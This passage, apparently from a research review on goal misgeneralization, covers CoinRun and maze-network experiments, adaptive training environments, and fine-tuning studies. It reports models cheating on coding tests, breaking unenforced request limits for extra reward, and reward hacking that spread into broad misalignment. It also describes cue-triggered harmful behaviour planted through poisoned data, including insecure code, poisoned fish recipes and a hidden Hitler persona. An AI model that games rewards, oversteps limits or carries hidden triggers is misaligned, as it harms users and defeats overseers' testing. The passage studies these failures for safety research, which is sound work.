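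In the example, the first stage fixes what the agent does in the T-mazes, and the second trains it in the ordinary ones. Each stage keeps the earlier guarantee and can't increase the worst regret among the remaining levels. ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, kept learning in experiments where standard regret-based training stalled. Working through every level is impractical in a large environment, so designers would have to stop after a limited number of stages. The method also can't correct a habit in a level that the agent can't tell apart from one covered earlier.

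### Adaptive environments for language models

In 2026, several groups adapted this approach to training language models. The space of possible levels is much larger for these models, because a level can be a reasoning problem or an entire program that the model interacts with. These experiments measured whether models became more capable, but did not test whether they stopped pursuing a proxy goal.

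The closest relative of ACCEL comes from Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*. A level in their method is a group of settings for a problem generator, such as the number of dice in a probability question and the number of faces on each. The program keeps a buffer of levels, favours those with high estimated regret and randomly changes their settings to create new ones. If a model solves s out of n attempts at a problem, the estimated regret is

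1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0.

With eight attempts, one success gives an estimate of 0.875, but no successes give 0.

On the dice task, this method reached 71.8% accuracy, while the best of the other methods reached 33.3%. Accuracy fell to 33.5% without the changes to existing levels and to 62.5% without the random new levels. As in the grid games, building new levels from useful old ones therefore mattered more than adding unrelated ones. The estimate has the same weakness as the max-latest one. If a model's habit makes it fail every attempt at a certain kind of problem, the estimated regret for those problems is zero.

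*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. One language model designs environments as computer programs and then tries to solve them. As the designer, it writes a hint for each environment. As the solver, it attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the difference in average reward is the estimated regret. In one example, the reward rose from 0.30 without the hint to 0.65 with it, so the estimated regret was 0.35.

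A hint could reveal a habit even if the model never succeeds without help. Suppose a model always fetches a key before going to a door, but in one environment the door is already open and fetching the key uses up the time limit. If the model succeeds when given a hint to check the door, the estimated regret is high. However, regret provides only 40% of the designer's reward in SPADE. The other 60% favours environments that the model solves without the hint in about 40% to 60% of attempts, so an environment in which the habit always fails would lose most of that 60%. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another system, GenEnv, that also rewards the generator for keeping the success rate near a target.

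SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on the better of two fixed sets of environments raised the score to 53.0. The designer needed outside documents to keep its environments varied. When Liu and colleagues removed them, it produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. A search that keeps returning to one task could easily miss a habit that shows up only in others.

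The designer in SPADE writes the reward function as well as the situation. Assuming that the reward is correct is therefore harder to justify than in a maze, where the same simple rule applies however the walls are arranged. The system checks that each program runs, and for tool-use tasks a language model checks that the available tools can meet every success criterion. An environment could pass these checks and still reward the wrong behaviour.

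*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) describes a different kind of search, in which a language model repeatedly diagnoses its own weaknesses and redesigns the generator that produces its training levels. The levels come from a grid game in which several agents must find their way at once. Reinforcement learning markedly improved the model's diagnoses. Because the model describes its weaknesses in words, it could identify a habit that numerical scores have missed, but only if it recognizes the habit as a weakness, and a model that treats collecting keys as part of the task might not.

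## What can an agent learn instead of the intended goal?

If an agent trained on distinguishing levels no longer runs past the coin in any of them, it may have learned to go for the coin, or it may have learned something else that works equally well in those levels.

The agent may learn a narrower proxy goal, such as "go to the coin if it is near the usual place, otherwise run right". It then behaves as intended across the range of situations it trained on, but not outside that range. Or it may learn a context-gated habit, in which it stops running right in levels that look like the ones where this lost reward, but still does it in levels that look like the original ones. Rats similarly resume pressing a lever when they return to the box where pressing used to be rewarded.

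### Why both survive the training

Suppose a designer trains an agent on 90,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the far right, and 10,000 added levels, with the coin somewhere in the right-hand half. The added levels come from a newer program that happens to draw a darker background. Three rules earn the highest possible reward in all 100,000 levels:

- Go to the coin.
- Go to the coin if it is in the right-hand half, otherwise run right.
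- Go to the coin if the background is dark, otherwise run right.

No training level has the coin in the left half or a moved coin on a light background, so training does not penalize the last two rules.

About 10% of these training levels are what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing for "run right", but none are distinguishing for the dark-background rule. By their Theorem 1, an agent could therefore still follow that rule even after perfect optimization. A search for high-regret levels could expose the rule, but only if the search program can change the background and the coin's position independently.

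The agent may learn neither of the faulty rules, which are more complicated than "go to the coin". Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with coins only in the last fifth of the level, and the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. An agent that already runs to the right may be more likely to learn a faulty rule, because it can fit the added levels by learning an exception to its habit.

### A maze network that usually went for the cheese

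*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of what an agent learned from this kind of training. It examines one of a series of networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained each network with the cheese in a region of a different size around the top right corner, and the region for this one was 5-by-5. When the cheese was outside that region, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

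The mouse starts at the bottom left, and there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner therefore start out the same and usually split later, at what the researchers call the decision square. They let the network play 10,000 mazes, then discarded those with the cheese inside the 5-by-5 region and those in which the mouse never has to choose because there is no decision square. This left 5,239 mazes. The filtering also removed mazes in which a mouse heading for the corner would come across the cheese on its way. Accidental successes of this kind complicate the CoinRun results.

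The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. The cheese was outside the 5-by-5 training region in all of them, so the network had not learned to go to the cheese only when it was in that region. It pursued cheese well beyond the region, but not reliably.

To find out what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of an outcome from several measurements. They tried 11 measurements of each maze and kept three that had the same effect in every version of the analysis:

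- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of three distances was larger. A formula based on these distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy in mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so the formula eliminated a little over a third of that baseline's errors.

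The distance to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. The rule "go to the cheese if it is near the usual place" would produce roughly this pattern, except that the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese seems to fade with distance instead of stopping at a boundary.

The straight-line distance to the cheese influences whether the mouse pursues it. This is surprising because the mouse has to walk around the walls, and a mouse that maximized its return would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it, though they are less confident about the straight-line distance than about the number of steps. The distances are strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In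 one maze, they lengthened the path to the cheese while keeping the two straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to pursue it.

Training on a larger region did not remove the influence of the corner. The researchers repeated the analysis on networks trained on regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. In all 13 networks, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese farther from the corner. The analysis didn't measure how often each network failed, but Langosco and colleagues had found that failures became rarer as the region grew. A designer who looked only at the failure rate could miss that the remaining failures followed the old pattern.

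Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, depending on the context. The regression supports the weaker claim that its choices depended on the maze. A single rule that weighs a pull towards the cheese against a pull towards the corner could produce the same statistics.

### Redirecting the mouse from inside the network

The mouse may have ignored distant cheese because the network failed to detect it. To investigate, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of the channels, activations were high at the cheese's location, and when the cheese moved, the high activations moved with it.

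The researchers then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they also carry some other information.

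When the researchers set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places close to the path from the start to the top right corner. When they copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse tended to go to the corner, just as it did with real cheese in such places. Failure to detect the cheese is therefore unlikely to explain why the mouse went to the corner. The network represented where the cheese was, but later layers seem to have given that information less influence when the cheese was far from its usual place.

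Parts of the network outside the 11 channels must also respond to the cheese. Editing all 11 redirected the mouse only slightly better than editing one, and putting real cheese at the target worked better than either.

Another experiment suggests that the pull towards the cheese and the pull towards the corner are partly separate. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without its cheese. When they subtracted the difference during play, the mouse largely ignored the cheese. They computed a similar difference for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the path reached higher into the top right. Adding this difference drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, and the two changes could be combined without interfering with each other. However, adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse pursue cheese more, and subtracting the corner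 difference didn't weaken the pull of the corner, so these edits could not remove the habit.

### Conditional misalignment in language models

Language models also show behaviour that depends on context. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result called emergent misalignment. Mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data seemed to prevent it. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the harmful answers often return when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the data.

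Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions that were not about code, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In one condition the model received only the question. In the other, it was also told to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Harmful answers, question only | Harmful answers, coding-style prompt |
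|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When only 10% of the training mixture was harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. But raising that share to 80% hardly lowered its rate of harmful answers under the coding-style prompt. Other coding-related prompts also brought the harmful answers back, including a question embedded in the code for a web application and a note that the user was a Python programmer.

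In a second experiment, the harmful and harmless examples were much more alike. The researchers generated recipes, added a poisonous ingredient to every recipe for fish or seafood, and left the others safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. The researchers then asked the models pairs of questions that differed only in a reference to fish or the sea. The table gives three of the eight pairs for GPT-4o trained on data with 20% poisonous recipes.

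| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe, so the model had learned more than how to poison fish dishes. GPT-4.1 separated the contexts less cleanly and gave some harmful answers to the ordinary questions even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

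Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then tried to repair it by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding-style prompt and about a tenth as many without it. With three training runs of 800 answers each, 0.41% would be about ten harmful answers. The rate is low, but an unmodified GPT-4o gave no harmful answers.

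The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model more likely to behave harmfully in general, and also links that behaviour to features of the harmful examples. Harmless conversations counteract the general increase, but they have less effect on the link because they contain few of those features.

### Dilution does not change the payoff

When designers move the coin, an agent that habitually runs right loses reward, but the fine-tuning experiments never penalised the harmful behaviour. Training pushed the model to imitate its examples, and every example of code was insecure, just as every fish recipe was poisonous. A model that wrote secure code would have matched the training data less well. Dubiński and colleagues diluted the harmful examples with unrelated ones. The equivalent of moving the coin would be to add many secure programs or safe fish recipes.

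We should therefore expect such data to produce behaviour that depends on the prompt, but the harmful behaviour spreads surprisingly widely once a cue is present. The experiments show that language models can display a behaviour when a cue is present and appear not to have it otherwise. They don't show how often this happens when the behaviour is no longer rewarded.

The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples someone else has chosen, rather than reinforcement learning. But Dubiński and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning case from Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked on tasks as agents. Here too, most of the corrective training took place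 in a different context from the original problem.

The reinforcement learning experiments in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) can be used to compare diluting violations with changing their payoff. A small language model had to complete jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limited the number of requests, but nothing enforced the limit, and extra requests earned extra reward. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks had a restrictive limit. The other tasks permitted the extra requests, which diluted the violations without penalizing them. After 128 updates, the model broke the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of its attempts at restricted tasks.

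In another experiment, Shen subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the model broke the limit.

| Training | Broke the limit for profit | Broke the limit at all | Used extra requests when permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 27.1% | 68.8% |
| Task reward only | 70.8% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Task reward with penalty | 0% | 8.3% | 93.8% |

The last column shows that the penalty made extra requests depend on permission, rather than teaching the model to avoid them altogether. Permission is the right cue here, and context-dependent behaviour is a problem only when the wrong cue controls it. The comparison with CoinRun isn't exact, since the unpenalized reward in Shen's tasks favoured the wrong behaviour, while the CoinRun reward was always correct. The penalty was also less effective on models that had already learned to break the limit, which only partly stopped doing so.

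### When a behaviour stays behind its cue

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked why some behaviours stay tied to the context in which a model learned them, while others spread. They fine-tuned two models to show four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), which produced 120 fine-tuned models in total. The researchers tested each model under its own training prompt and under the others, then subtracted the behaviour's average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference means that the behaviour stayed tied to the training prompt.

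Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each system prompt changed the model's internal activations compared with no special prompt. The larger this change, the more narrowly the behaviour stayed tied to the prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. They explain this by supposing that a model has a default character which influences its behaviour in every context. On this account, training in an ordinary context changes that character, while training in an unusual one mostly changes how the model behaves there.

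If the same holds for corrective training, designers should make the added situations look as ordinary as possible, because a correction learned in strange-looking levels might not carry over to ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues studied the spread of unwanted behaviours, not corrections, so this remains to be tested.

They also produced gating on purpose. While teaching one model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they penalized any change in its behaviour without that prompt. It mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under other prompts, compared with 56.0% and 39.4% without the penalty. When they used a similar penalty with reinforcement learning, cheating on coding problems fell from 49.8% to 0.2% even under the training prompt. They suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, which left little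 for the reward to reinforce. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on examples of the behaviour whether or not it would have tried it. This is another reason not to assume that gating is as common after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning.

### A gated habit can still be an improvement

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the methods they tested usually reduce harmful behaviour even when the cue is present. They report that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code alone gives harmful answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt suggests coding. When insecure code made up 20% of the training mixture, the rates were below 0.4% and 22.3%.

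Suppose that 5% of users' prompts resemble code. The model trained on insecure code alone would give harmful answers at an overall rate of

0.05 × 65% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 22%,

while the rate for the model trained on the mixture would be at most

0.05 × 22.3% + 0.95 × 0.4% ≈ 1.5%.

The prompts behind these figures may not be strictly comparable, but the reduction is large. It would be much smaller in a product for programmers, where nearly every prompt contains the cue.

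Gating reduces the chance of discovering the problem by even more. Anyone who tests the first model will see harmful answers almost immediately. If one in 1,000 test prompts resembles code, the second model will give a harmful answer in response to the cue only about once in 4,500 prompts. Developers may then release a model they would otherwise have corrected.

### Testing for each outcome

In the CoinRun example at the start of this section, all three rules succeed in every training level, so a test can tell them apart only if it uses a combination of background and coin position that training left out.

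| Background | Position of the coin | "Go to the coin" | Right-hand-half rule | Dark-background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Right-hand half | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Light | Moved within the right-hand half | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Runs right |
| Dark | Left-hand half | Goes to the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin |
| Light | Left-hand half | Goes to the coin | Runs right | Runs right |

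To test for a narrower proxy, designers can move the coin in small steps from well inside the trained range to well outside it. If the agent has learned the intended goal, its success should depend only on how hard the coin is to reach. A sudden drop at the edge of the range would indicate that it learned the boundary, while a gradual decline would resemble the maze network's results. One test just outside the range isn't enough, since that network usually reached cheese it hadn't been trained to pursue. Armstrong and colleagues found that an agent can also collect coins by accident, so tests are more informative where the routes to the coin and the proxy separate.

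To test for a context-gated habit, designers should restore the look of the original levels but keep the coin away from its usual place. They know what those levels looked like, so they don't have to guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that someone testing a language model without access to its training data would guess the right one.

Changing one feature at a time shows which feature causes a failure. If a designer changes the background, the obstacles and the coin's position together, any of them could be the cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed only the cheese's position in a maze. The paired fish questions and Shen's paired tasks, which differed only in what the instructions allowed, follow the same principle.

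However, some habits appear only when two cues occur together. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the training data included 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all with an unusual formatting instruction. During training, the researchers also told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, hoping that this would explain the answers and keep the persona from appearing elsewhere. Most of the models seldom or never called themselves Hitler when they received only the formatting instruction, and they showed nothing unusual without that instruction. When they received both instructions, they called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some did so even when the second instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares several words with the original but means the opposite.

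Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With ten features that can each take two values, there are 10 single changes from the original situation, 45 pairs of changes and 1,024 combinations in total. Designers can test the single changes and the pairs, then sample from the rest.

Rare failures also take many tests to detect. At the 0.41% rate that remained after later fine-tuning, an evaluator who already knew the right cue would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. A few dozen clean results would be weak evidence that the behaviour was gone.

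## Is the habit removed or only outweighed?

An agent that used to run right and now goes for the coin may have lost the old habit, or it may still have the habit but respond more strongly to the coin. Its behavior looks the same either way while a coin is in view, but the difference matters if the coin is missing or if later training rewards running right again.

### Why correction can stop early

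A simplified model shows how a habit can survive successful training. Suppose an agent can go to a goal object that earns a reward of 1, go to a habitual object that earns nothing, or go to neither. Let g be the value the agent attaches to the goal and h the value it attaches to the habitual object, with 0 for neither. The agent chooses by a softmax, a rule that turns values into probabilities:

p(goal) = eᵍ / (eᵍ + eʰ + 1)

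p(habit) = eʰ / (eᵍ + eʰ + 1)

The expected reward is p(goal), and training changes each value in proportion to its effect on that reward. Brown and Young derive the two effects as part of a larger model:

- The goal's value rises at the rate p(goal) × (1 − p(goal)).
- The habitual object's value falls at the rate p(goal) × p(habit).

As p(goal) approaches 1, both rates approach 0, because the agent already gets nearly all the reward and weakening the habit further would add almost nothing. Both rates are also small when the agent hardly ever chooses the goal, so a very strong habit is slow to correct.

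Dividing one rate by the other shows that for each unit the goal's value rises, the habitual object's value falls by eʰ / (eʰ + 1). This fraction is also the probability that the agent would choose the habitual object if the goal were absent. The quantity g + h − e⁻ʰ therefore stays constant during training, so we can calculate how much of the habit is left at any point. The table does this for an agent that starts with g = 0 and h = 2.

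| Goal chosen when both objects are present | Value of the habitual object | Habitual object chosen when the goal is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (before training) | 2.00 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.96 | 72% |
| 90% | −0.01 | 50% |
| 99% | −0.82 | 31% |
| 99.9% | −1.36 | 20% |

An agent that chooses the goal 99% of the time would still go to the habitual object in nearly a third of cases if the goal were absent. More training would weaken the habit further, but more and more slowly. If the training levels had contained only the goal, h would not have changed, and the last column would still be 88%.

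Designers could correct the habit more strongly by adding levels that contain the habitual object but no goal, where approaching the object loses reward. If the loss is 1, the object's value falls in these levels at the rate p(habit) × (1 − p(habit)). For the agent in the 99% row, this is 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21, compared with about 0.003 in levels that contain both objects.

A real network doesn't store one number for each object, and an agent makes many small moves instead of a single choice. Objects also share features, so training an agent to value one object can change how it values others.

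### Two goals in succession

Brown and Young built shared features into their model and compared it with real agents. Each agent trained for 3 million steps to reach one object in a maze, and most then trained for another 3 million, usually on a different object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

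Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To measure this across all the agents, the researchers compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents trained the same way except that another feature replaced it.

The softmax model predicts this persistence. In these training runs, the current goal was the only object in each maze, so the agents lost nothing in the second stage by continuing to value features of an earlier goal. The result shows that a preference doesn't fade merely because the agent stops using it, but not that the preference would survive training that penalized it.

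In Brown and Young's model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises that sum until it reaches a target, written v*. The final result is approximately

w = w₀ + [(v* − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Here φ has a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for every other feature. The vectors w₀ and w describe the agent's preferences before and after training. The saliency matrix S determines how easily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. Each stage of training is a projection that moves the agent's preferences by the shortest route to a point where the current goal has the target value, leaving everything else unchanged.

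The formula is easiest to follow when S is the identity matrix, so that all features gain value equally easily and don't affect one another. It then divides the difference between the target and the goal's present value equally among the goal's features. The table shows an agent that trains on a red cross and then on a blue cross, with a target of 1.

| Stage | Red | Blue | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a blue cross |
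|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the blue cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the blue cross is already worth 0.5 because of its shape. Training only has to add another 0.5, split equally between "blue" and "cross". This also raises the value of the red cross, although it never appears in this stage. If the agent were then offered both, under the softmax rule it would choose the red cross 48% of the time, the blue cross 38% and neither 14%.

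An agent trained only on the blue cross would have given "blue" a value of 0.5 instead of 0.25. In the real agents, too, a feature shared by both goals gained value at the expense of the new feature.

Real features differ in how easily they gain value. Brown and Young estimated S from their data and found that crosses influenced preferences more than any other feature. With this estimate and otherwise the same assumptions, the example ends with values of about 0.30 for red, 0.08 for blue and 0.92 for cross. The agent would have learned to pursue the blue cross mostly because it was a cross.

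In 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%, so the earlier stage mattered. A version that used both stages but not their order was right in 87.1%, almost as often as the full model.

### Keeping the old object in view

Brown and Young also trained 190 agents with a distractor in the mazes of at least one stage, bringing the total to 298. A distractor is a second object that earns nothing. In the model, it adds a term to the update that lowers the value of its own features.

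If the red cross had stayed in the mazes as a distractor while the agent trained on the blue cross, "blue" would have gained value and "red" would have lost it. "Cross" would have changed little, because the goal's term in the update raises it and the distractor's term lowers it. The update therefore mainly changes the value of features that distinguish the goal from the distractor. This is a reason to keep the old means in the added levels instead of removing it.

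The model was fitted only to agents trained without distractors, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained with distractors. Its average error was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for treating every outcome as equally likely. However, the persistence result comes only from agents trained without distractors, so it doesn't measure how much value an old goal loses when it stays in view.

All the agents used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent with a single random seed. The many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for the single seed, but not for the lack of other architectures or tasks.

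### Training without the misleading cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, had already found something similar in image classifiers. They took photos in ten classes and added a small box to some of them, in a position that revealed the class. In one experiment, 60% of the training photos had the box. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 photos without boxes.

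The researchers tested whether the network still relied on the box by moving the box to a random position in the photos, and by keeping the box in place but swapping the photo for one from another class. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, retraining only the network's last layer, and connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), the researchers' own method.

| Method | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with the box in a random position | Answers matching the box after the photo was swapped |
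|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning was the best method on clean photos, but the network still usually followed the box when one was present. The clean photos had taught it to recognize objects without a box and had never penalized it for using one. The equivalent of a distinguishing level would therefore be a photo with its box in the wrong place, not a clean photo.

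Ordinary fine-tuning removed the reliance on the box in two situations. The first was when the learning rate was large, so the weights changed more at each step. This can also damage useful features, leaving fine-tuning with little advantage over training from scratch. The second was when every original training photo had a box. That network had learned nothing about the photos themselves, so it had to develop a new way of classifying them. A network that had learned to use both the box and the photo's content could keep using the box when it was available.

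CBFT is based on a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues about what happens when you move in a straight line from one network's weights to another's. They conjecture that if performance drops somewhere along this line, even after allowing for equivalent arrangements of the same neurons, the two networks rely on different features. Their experiments support this, and they prove it for a simple network with one hidden layer.

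CBFT therefore trains the network on clean photos while changing its weights in a particular way. Somewhere on the straight line between the new weights and the original ones, the network must perform poorly on photos with boxes. CBFT also makes the network's average internal response to each class similar with and without the box. Both parts were important to the result.

The method requires photos with and without the cue, so designers have to know what the cue is. It also worked less well on a harder task with 100 classes. When 90% of the original photos in that task had the cue, 46.0% of the network's answers still matched the cue after CBFT.

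### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers have computed into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that when a classifier relies on the wrong feature, it has often learned the right one too, but its last layer gives the right one too little weight.

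Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. When every training image had a matching background, the network classified only 38.4% of birds correctly in the worst-performing combination of bird and background. On images with a plain grey background, it classified 94% of the harder type of bird correctly, about the same as a network trained on balanced data. The network could therefore recognize the birds, but it relied on the background when the image showed land or water.

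Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination. In the standard version of Waterbirds, where 95% of backgrounds match, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a hair-colour task, where few of the blond people were men, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The background information is outweighed here, not removed, because the researchers didn't change the earlier layers. Those layers still compute everything about the background that they did before, so someone could bring the old behaviour back by training another last layer on the original images.

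The much poorer result for last-layer retraining in Lubana and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this. Their retraining photos had no boxes, while the balanced Waterbirds images included many birds against the wrong background, so relying on the background led to mistakes. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, confirm that the method works mainly because the retraining data is balanced. Retraining gave no improvement when its data had the same imbalance as the original data.

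A network retrained on balanced data can still rely partly on the wrong feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on images of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the retrained network correctly classified 95.8% of benign lesions with a patch and only 77.7% of those without one.

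Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when the image contained one. A new last layer can change the weight given to such a neuron, but it can't separate the neuron's response to the lesion from its response to the patch. The researchers caution that these maps may not be accurate.

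### Selecting between policies a model already has

Reinforcement learning may be especially likely to leave old behaviour in place. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in language models and robots. When both methods performed similarly on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing abilities. Among the policies that solve the new task, it tended to find one that behaved much like the original model on that task. This tendency could also preserve a habit that the new task doesn't penalize.

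In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme case. They fine-tuned a small language model to imitate two policies, called Alice and Bob. The model answered multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels. Each response began with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was following. After fine-tuning, it followed each about half the time.

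The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on those labelled B. Training on label B had the reverse effect. The model could still answer the questions it now refused, but training had selected a whole policy, including its refusals.

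The same thing happened with other models, including larger ones. A 27-billion-parameter model went from 46% to 92% on the trained label and from 44% to 0% on the other. It also happened without labels when the two policies answered different kinds of questions. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on science questions fell from 37% to 0%.

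Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with an idealized model in which the policies are fixed and training changes only their weights. If Alice always earns 1 and Bob always earns 0, the underlying score for Bob falls at the rate p(Alice) × p(Bob), the same expression as for the habitual object above. The researchers prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one approaches zero but never reaches it in a finite amount of training.

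Another experiment shows how a rarely used policy can return. Each question carried a year from 2024 to 2027, and under each of three policies the model answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The researchers fine-tuned the model mostly on the policy with the 2024 cutoff, then trained it by reinforcement learning, first on questions from 2025 and then on those from 2026.

| Stage | Most common policy | Accuracy on questions from 2027 |
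|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 2024 cutoff (78%) | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | 2025 cutoff (81%) | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | 2026 cutoff (96%) | 0% |

The policy with the 2026 cutoff supplied only 5% of the original examples. Training on 2025 questions gave it no advantage over the policy with the 2025 cutoff, since both answer them correctly. The 2026 policy was still available when the next round of training favoured it. Reweighting the three policies could not have produced correct answers for 2027, because none of them gave correct answers for that year.

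These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select a policy without correcting its faults elsewhere. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers put the policies into the model and chose the faults. The researchers describe the results as existence proofs that may not closely resemble natural failures. An agent that learned to run to the right by trial and error may not contain a complete alternative policy. Training could also change the policies rather than only choose among them.

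### Removing the goal

The simplest way to look for an outweighed habit is to remove what outweighs it. Designers can remove the coin from a level, or leave it there and remove its effect inside the network (called ablation), as the maze network study did with the cheese.

If the agent runs right when no coin is in sight, that alone isn't evidence of a habit, because exploring to the right may be a sensible way to look for a coin. The designers need to compare it with an agent that trained with randomly placed coins from the start. If the corrected agent runs right much more often than the comparison agent, part of the old habit has probably survived.

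Designers can also ablate the part of the network they think produces the habit. If the agent then stops running right in levels without a coin, they have found at least part of the mechanism. If nothing changes, the habit may be gone, or they may have ablated the wrong part. In the maze network, subtracting the activity associated with the corner didn't weaken the agent's tendency to go there.

### Probing

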